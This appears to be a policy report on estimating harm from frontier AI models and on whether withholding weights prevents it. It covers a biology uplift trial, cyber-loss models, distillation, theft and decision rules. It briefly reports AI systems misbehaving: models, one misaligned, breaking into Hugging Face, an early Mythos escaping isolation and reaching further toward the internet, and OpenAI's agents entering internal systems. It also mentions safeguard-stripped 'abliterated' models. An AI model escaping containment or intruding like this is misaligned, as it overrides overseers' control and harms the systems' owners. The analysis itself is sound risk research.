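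### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence about the success link in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these people, 76 had only ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off.

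Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

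Participants' partial progress suggests that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that ratio applied to the success link in the invented example, the expected deaths would rise from 5,000 to about 7,100, with a range from 3,700 to 13,100.

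The trial also shows that a written test can be a poor predictor of practical help. According to Anterola and colleagues, two of the models available to participants scored about 35 and 41 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, on which human experts score about 22 percent. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers when people asked which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

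The trial could not measure several things. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the space or join the tasks into one project. They were novices with four hours of training in using AI, so the results are only weak evidence about experts. The models are now more than a year old, and nobody had fine-tuned them for the work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Because the researchers assigned people to the tasks, the trial also did not measure how many people would try to make a weapon. AI could change that number just by making the project look feasible.

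### Expert forecasts of epidemics

For the other links in biology, analysts mostly have to ask experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

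An increase of 1.2 percentage points would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. If the average epidemic killed 10 million, the same increase would add 120,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how far the typical death toll would exceed 100,000, which these percentages don't measure.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research institute GovAI, estimates the deaths that could follow from a hypothetical test result. In this scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Using past cases and expert opinion, the report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.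 Dividing the added deaths by the rise in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open weights is about eight times as high as GovAI's yearly figure. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, partly because GovAI's covers only lone attackers, not organised groups or states.

The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check how good such forecasts are, because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict the results beforehand. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

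| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecast for the group with AI was five times too high. The forecasters who knew most about the work did worst, though the groups were small, so the ranking may be partly luck. They were forecasting the result of a defined experiment only months away, and nobody can check a forecast about epidemics so quickly.

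The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range became much narrower. The forecasters may have come to agree more without becoming more accurate, because they had read the same material and seen each other's answers.

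Parry and colleagues also asked people for their forecasts if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. That fivefold difference only about doubled the median forecast of an outbreak, to 0.7 percent. This makes sense if most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. It may also reflect the wording of the question, which counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, since a leak from a professional laboratory has little to do with whether a novice can grow cells.

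### Models of cyber losses

Cybercrime happens every day, so an analyst can at least start from records. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, including about $100 billion of spending on defence. Its 90 percent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even this baseline could be off by a factor of several. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, partly because many victims never report the crime.

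Anterola and colleagues built on that total to estimate the harm that would be added if Anthropic gave the public hosted access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the loss, then subtracted the harm without AI. They estimated $67.9 billion of added harm a year. About 73 percent of it would come from common crimes such as phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

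They then multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on the type of release. This factor is 1 for public hosted access, lower for vetted users and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public hosted access. Nobody has measured whether vetting achieves that, or what the factor for open weights should be.

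The researchers chose most of these inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. The dollar result scales directly with the baseline, so the GovAI interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Their model leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which matter most for phishing and other common crimes. If better defences cancelled 75 percent of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. On the other hand, the model ties the number of attacks to the number of attackers today. With autonomous software agents, computing power could limit the number of attacks instead.

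*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For ransomware against small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each link. Because expert time is expensive, the researchers had an AI model play five kinds of specialist and make the estimates for the other eight attacks. In these estimates, AI of late 2025 raised the expected losses in seven of the nine.

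The simulated experts are a weak point. In the one case that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses, in places more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage, which tests measure least, than about the chances of success.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers could make full use of the model. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack, for which there is no baseline to multiply. Even so, their work is more explicit than usual practice. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) points out that companies and researchers still mostly describe the likelihood of cyber losses in words.

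In biology, Anterola's group declined to estimate a total. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the typical loss, so there are no data to correct a wrong estimate. The damage from a misaligned system is even harder to estimate, because an analyst would have to count running copies instead of criminals, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control.

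### Heavy tails

In two of the nine cyber models, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss, partly because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline. This cut off the largest losses and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that analysts should estimate the extremes separately.

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of a heavy tail. It gives the chance that a loss L is larger than some amount x:

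P(L > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. The median loss is m × 2^(1/α), and the mean is m × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of a loss above 1,000m | Share of the mean from losses above 1,000m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6m | 3m | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
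| 1.1 | 1.9m | 11m | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |

When the index falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median loss rises by less than a fifth, but the mean nearly quadruples. With an index of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from the largest one in 2,000 incidents. An analyst with records of 100 incidents would have about a 95 percent chance of having seen no loss that large.

The index is also uncertain because it has to be estimated from the records. If the estimate from 100 incidents is 1.3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.05 to 1.55. The mean loss could then be anywhere from under 3 to about 21 times the minimum loss, even if the Pareto formula is exactly right.

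Past records may not be a reliable guide to future damage, and the world may change while the analyst collects them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses quadrupled between 2017 and 2024. The events that worry people most are also far larger than any in the records. One GovAI report, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers an attack on the US power grid that would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A formula fitted to past attacks gives a probability for such a blackout, but that probability comes almost entirely from the formula's shape rather than from evidence.

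### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or lower, their mean is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling because there is only so much to lose, but the estimated average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that ceiling.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an analyst with limited data doesn't know how wide it is and has to average over many possible widths. The result has a heavier tail than any single bell curve. Weitzman also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, the heavy tail and the unlimited harm make the expected loss infinite. In that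 case, society should be willing to give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst future.

William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in particular that the harm grows without limit as consumption falls. People with such preferences would spend nearly all their income to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck added that if the harm is limited, a heavy tail no longer guarantees a larger loss than a thin one. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either, but he argued that the finite answer depends heavily on where the limit is set.

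The theorem identifies a real difficulty in estimating AI harm, although its critics are right that it can't supply a number. Collecting more data on ordinary incidents does little to settle how bad the worst ones could be, so two careful analysts could agree about every recorded fraud and break-in and still reach totals that differ a hundredfold.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A developer might try to avoid these problems by arguing that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained the trouble with this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote after physicists had calculated that a new particle accelerator was safe. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is right. The overall probability also has to include the chance that it is wrong:

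overall risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1 percent if this one did. Then

overall risk = 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and the possible mistake accounts for ten in a million of that. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely help, because the risk from the mistake would remain. A second, independent argument would help more, since both arguments would have to fail.

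Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. For AI, an assumed error rate of one in 1,000 would be too optimistic. Anthropic found oversights in its testing of Mythos Preview late in the process, and the experts who forecast the laboratory trial were wrong by a factor of five. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten and the other numbers stay the same, the overall risk is about 1,000 in a million.

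Correcting a risk estimate for a small chance of error matters much less when the stated risk is already large. A developer that estimates a 2 percent risk learns little from the correction, so it matters mainly for claims that a model is almost perfectly safe.

A common objection is that this reasoning can exaggerate any risk. Someone could claim that a new calculator app might end civilisation, allow a one in 1,000 chance that the engineers who disagree are wrong, assume a 1 percent risk if they are, and arrive at a risk of ten in a million. If a risk that size were enough to block a release, nobody could release anything.

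The reply is that the 1 percent needs its own justification. If the engineers' argument turned out to be worthless, people would still know that developers have released millions of apps and that none has ended civilisation, so the risk would still be tiny. The formula overstates the risk only if someone puts in too high a number.

This answers the objection for calculators, but less well for AI. Earlier open-weight models have not caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence that a similar model won't either. It is much weaker evidence about a model that can do things no earlier model could. For such a model, the "risk if flawed" is a judgement, and informed people differ enormously on it. An argument that a model is dangerous may also be flawed. Correcting for possible flaws therefore adds a good deal to a very small estimate of risk and may lower a very large one.

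## Whether withholding a model prevents the harm

Withholding a model prevents only the part of the estimated harm that would not happen anyway. A competitor may publish a similar model a few months later, or a thief may copy the weights. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company without being released. Withholding the model also deprives defenders of a tool they might have used.

### How far open models trail closed ones

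From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models using an index that combines scores from many capability tests. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, and measured the time since then. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

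The rule is lenient because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag grows to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. A post on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people running private tests often access open models through outside hosting services, which may make the models look worse than they are.

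Hacking skill needs its own measurement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, some for novices and others for experts, and on attacks against simulated company networks. The main network has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from October 2026.

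| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its own tests the lag has shortened. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two organisations use different tests. All these figures measure the lag behind models that companies have made public or let outsiders test. The lag behind models that companies keep to themselves is longer.

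### The example of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The company claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). If that claim is accurate, withholding Fable's weights would have kept its general abilities from the public for only a few weeks.

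On hacking tests, however, K3 was far behind the leading American models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76 percent. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. A developer worried about hacking should therefore judge the benefit of withholding a model by the lag in hacking ability, which may be much longer than the lag in general ability.

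A developer that publishes its own weights has to compare itself with other open-weight developers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on August 28, and by its own tests the model was much better than K3 at turning flaws into attacks. If Moonshot had withheld K3, criminals would have waited 32 days longer for an open model at least that good at this task. (Z.ai might have taken longer without a rival to keep up with.)

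Anthropic gained more time by withholding Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch was January or February, well before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By that measure, the best open model still hadn't caught up with Mythos more than four months after the announcement. AISI had warned that the lag it measured could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos, because Mythos was an unusually large jump.

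Not everyone can run a large model, even after it is published. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). But this barrier is temporary. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models within a year. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI's longest attack runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

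### What a few months can buy

The value of a delay depends on how long defenders need. Suppose an equivalent open model will appear after L months, and defenders need D months to build a defence that stops the harm. If the harm would otherwise continue at a steady rate until the defence is ready, and the developer gives defenders the model at once, then

share of harm prevented by withholding = L / D

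The share of the harm that a delay prevents is the length of the delay divided by the time the defence takes, up to 100 percent. A six-month delay prevents all the harm if the defence takes six months, but only 10 percent if it takes five years.

With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the company's improved methods for directing them, so an organisation with the same access but less skill would probably have fixed fewer.

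A fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, because some users are slow to update. Attackers can study the fix in the meantime, and AI has made this much easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done the same with fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced a working attack on each of six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 apiece. A burst of fixes can therefore leave people who update slowly in more danger for a while.

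A delay also has little value if nobody uses it. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a future in which many people can build dangerous AI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thinks this is more likely if small teams stay close behind the leaders and companies are bad at keeping secrets. Those same conditions shorten the delay that withholding provides. A lead might still give a company time for safety work. Bostrom feared that openness about code and science could make the race to advanced AI so close that a developer could not use any safety method that slowed it down without falling behind. The formula leaves out this benefit of withholding, which exists only if the company uses its lead for safety work instead of for staying ahead.

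### Theft

Competitors could shorten the lag by stealing the weights, so a developer that withholds a model also has to guard them. RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs at best. At level 3 it can defend against more advanced criminal groups or disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state.

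In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing security level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is one person's undated estimate, and companies do not publish their levels. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents got into its internal systems, which gives some support to the view that leading companies' security is imperfect.

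The size of a model's files gives its developer some protection against theft. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need about three and a half hours to copy a model as large as K3. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about two weeks, and staff would have more time to notice. Research methods are harder to protect. A later RAND report points out that they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories, and that people can leak them by talking or by leaving a screen visible. A rival who learned the methods would still have to train a model, but could do it sooner.

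Theft gives fewer people access to a model than publication does, because a thief will probably keep it secret. But the well-resourced groups that Tse and colleagues worry about most are also the most likely to be able to steal a closed model. Withholding a model may therefore prevent less harm than we would expect from the number of people it shuts out. Defenders outside the company would also have to defend against a stolen model without a copy to study.

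### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but hosted access lets competitors distill those models too.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not stand out. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies were using third-party services to get around its restrictions. By September, the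 US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA were warning of large-scale campaigns by six Chinese companies against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

It is less clear how much these campaigns achieved. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, but CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government knew. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because the government's order in June meant that Fable was available to the public for less than four weeks in all before Moonshot launched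 K3. That might have been enough for the last stages of training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's attack skill through its own training. *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, says the simplest explanation for the model's quality is the company's competence.

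If The Decoder is right, filters on a hosted model stop individual criminals and also limit which abilities spread to competitors. Competitors cannot train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. A developer that withholds the weights but sells access has to expect competitors to catch up sooner, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

### Harm inside the company

Refusing to publish a model reduces misuse because fewer people can run it without restrictions. It does little about misalignment, since a misaligned model can do harm without anyone misusing it, as soon as its developer runs it. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

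A model can cause harm without being released. Three OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and two of them had never been released, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A person familiar with the matter said that one of the unreleased models was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training. The models did in hours what would typically take a talented human hacker a couple of weeks. In April, Anthropic described a smaller case in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then took further steps to reach the wider internet.

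Withholding a model reduces the number of chances it has to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of a million. The public would give it 100 million tasks a day, and the company's staff would give it one million. Public use would then produce 100 serious mistakes a day, and internal use would produce one. If every mistake did the same damage, withholding the model would prevent 99 percent of the harm. But an internal model may run with fewer filters and have access to the company's code and to the systems that train the next model. If an internal mistake did 100 times as much damage as a public one, withholding the model would prevent only half of the harm.

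A model that a company withholds but uses internally can also affect later models, including ones the company releases, by writing their code or generating their training data. Outsiders are less likely to notice problems in a model they cannot use. A developer worried about misalignment therefore needs protections in place when training begins, whatever it later decides about release.

### What defenders lose

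Hugging Face first tried to investigate the break-in with leading closed models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, their safeguards misclassified the company's attempts at reverse engineering (figuring out how the attackers' software worked) as an attack. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run without asking anyone's permission.

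Strictly speaking, the obstacle was the filters, not the lack of weights. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. Having that access beforehand might have solved the problem, but a small firm or a hospital may not think of applying until it is under attack. An open model also lets a victim keep sensitive records on its own machines, which matters when the records contain stolen passwords. Without an open model, the victim in this case would have depended on the same industry whose agents had attacked it.

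The companies behind the July letter concluded that defenders generally need models comparable to those of attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic named Papadatos, who calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

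Attackers adopt open models quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and that by June 25 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. The article also quotes the security company Graphistry recommending the model for defensive work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that researchers at the company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face listed as "abliterated", meaning they have been altered to stop refusing requests.

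None of this measures whether attackers or defenders gain more. In software, attackers probably gain sooner, because they can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and wait for people to install it. Defenders may gain more over time, because they can check their own code before anyone else sees it, and one installed fix stops every attacker who relied on that flaw. Giving defenders early access lets them start repairs before attackers have the model, and Mozilla's repairs show that this can work. Organisations that nobody has vetted, or that run old equipment they can't easily update, gain the least from this head start and are also the least likely to benefit from open weights.

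### Why biology is different

The measured lags do not apply to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and Epoch's general index does not measure help with weapons. An open model could match a closed one sooner in biology than in hacking, or much later if the open model's developer filtered the training data well.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* considers it plausible that models will make a sudden jump in biological skill, like Mythos's jump in hacking, within six to twelve months. It also notes that detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Amodei warned that a defence could take years.

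On the other hand, defenders in biology lose less when a developer withholds the weights. A vaccine laboratory can do much of its work with hosted access, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders without any advanced model. Hosting also lets the developer catch misuse. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, which it could not have done if those people had been using a downloaded model.

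In biology, a developer that withholds its weights may prevent only a small share of the harm unless others withhold theirs too, but even a small share can be many deaths. If Greenblatt is right that openly published models of this kind would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, delaying them by six months would save about 50,000 lives in expectation, even if someone else published an equivalent model afterwards.

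## How uncertainty about harm should enter the decision

A developer that knows how much harm a delay would prevent if its model were dangerous may still not know whether to delay, because the model may be harmless. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, and these rules can lead to different decisions from the same numbers.

In an invented example, publishing a model's weights now brings benefits worth $20 million. Delaying publication for testing reduces the benefits to $15 million, because people go without the model in the meantime. The model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of $500 million. The test never fails a safe model, but it may miss a dangerous one.

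| Choice | Model is safe | Dangerous, and the test catches it | Dangerous, and the test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −480 | −480 |
| Wait, and publish if the model passes | 15 | 0 | −485 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A dangerous model still brings its benefits, so publishing one now comes to 20 − 500, or −480.)

### Maximising expected value

The most familiar rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total:

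choose the action c with the largest Σ π(s) × w(c, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (such as "the model is dangerous"), π(s) is its probability, and w(c, s) is the value of action c in that state.

Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.02 × 500 = 10. If the test catches every dangerous model, waiting is worth 0.98 × 15 = 14.7, so the developer should wait. To find the probability of danger, d, at which the two choices are equally good, set their values equal:

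20 − 500d = 15 × (1 − d)

This gives 5 = 485d, so d is about 1 percent. Below that, the developer should publish now.

If the test catches only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 14.7 − 0.01 × 485 = 9.85, and publishing now is slightly better. More generally, waiting is better when the share of dangerous models the test catches, multiplied by d, exceeds about 1.03 percent. When d is 2 percent, the test has to catch at least about 52 percent of dangerous models to be worth the delay.

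The result also depends on how much of the harm would happen anyway. If 80 percent of it would, publishing a dangerous model adds a loss of only 100. Publishing now is then worth 18, more than waiting for even a perfect test, and the break-even probability rises to about 6 percent.

The main objection to this rule is that nobody knows the probability. A developer that believes d is 0.5 percent should publish now, and one that believes it is 2 percent should wait for a perfect test, but no existing evidence can show which is right. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) call strong beliefs without a credible basis "incredible certitude." The size of the loss may be just as uncertain, especially if losses have a heavy tail.

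A developer with a good test can make a reasonable choice without knowing d precisely. As d rises from 0.5 to 5 percent, the value of publishing immediately falls from 17.5 to −5, while the value of waiting for a perfect test falls only from 14.9 to about 14.3.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

A developer that cannot state any probabilities could look at the worst result of each action and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin:

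choose the action c with the largest min over s of w(c, s)

If the test is perfect, the worst result of publishing now is −480, while the worst result of waiting or of never publishing is 0. Waiting is better than never publishing because both give 0 if the model is dangerous, but waiting gives 15 if it is safe.

If the test can miss a danger, the worst result of waiting is −485, and a developer following maximin would never publish. If it had to choose between publishing now and waiting, it would publish now, because the worst result of that is −480, which is slightly better. This is odd, because waiting gives the developer a chance to catch the danger.

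The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that maximin is too pessimistic. A developer following it would make the same decision even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the benefits of a safe model were a thousand times larger. In this example, the developer would publish only if the added loss were below 20, meaning that more than 96 percent of the harm would happen even without publication. The rule is easier to defend for a loss that nobody could recover from, but even then people would have to agree on which disasters are plausible enough to count.

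### Minimising the greatest regret

Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule based on regret, which is the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same state. The developer finds the greatest possible regret for each action and chooses the action for which it is smallest:

choose the action c with the smallest max over s of [best value possible in s − w(c, s)]

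With a perfect test, publishing now could leave the developer 480 worse off than the best choice. Never publishing could leave it 20 worse off, and waiting at most 5. If the developer follows the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, it should wait. Dominitz and Manski find this rule appealing because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one, though they do not claim it is always superior.

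With an imperfect test, the greatest possible regret is 480 for publishing now, 485 for waiting and 20 for never publishing. A developer who wants to minimize the greatest regret should therefore never publish, which is also the choice under maximin.

One objection is that the ranking of two actions can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a contract requires eventual release, so never publishing is not an option. If the test misses a danger, publishing now is then the best available action, and waiting is only 5 worse. The greatest regret becomes 5 for waiting and 480 for publishing now, so waiting ranks far higher. If never publishing is allowed again, waiting ranks below publishing now, although nothing about either action has changed. Like maximin, the rule also ignores how likely each state is.

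### Keeping the option open

Publishing an AI can't be undone, but a developer who waits can usually still publish it later. Economists first worked out the value of keeping such a choice open for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural areas. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Someone who preserves land in the first period can decide again in the second, after learning what it is worth, but development in the first period can't be undone.

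Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and decided everything at the start. That leaves out the chance to choose differently after learning more. For a model release, the missing amount is

option value = E[max(publish later, withhold)] − max(E[publish later], E[withhold])

where E means the expected value. The first term lets the developer choose after seeing the test result, and the second makes it choose beforehand. With a perfect test, the first term is 14.7. Without any test, publishing later would be worth 15 − 10 = 5, so the option value is 9.7. The delay costs 5, so waiting is worthwhile. With a test that catches half of dangerous models, the option value is 4.85, just short of the cost of the delay.

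Preserving option value is therefore a way of applying expected value properly, and it leads to the same decisions. It does not always favour waiting. The option value is never negative, because a developer can ignore what it learns, but it is zero if the developer learns nothing that could change its decision. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information as three conditions for option value.

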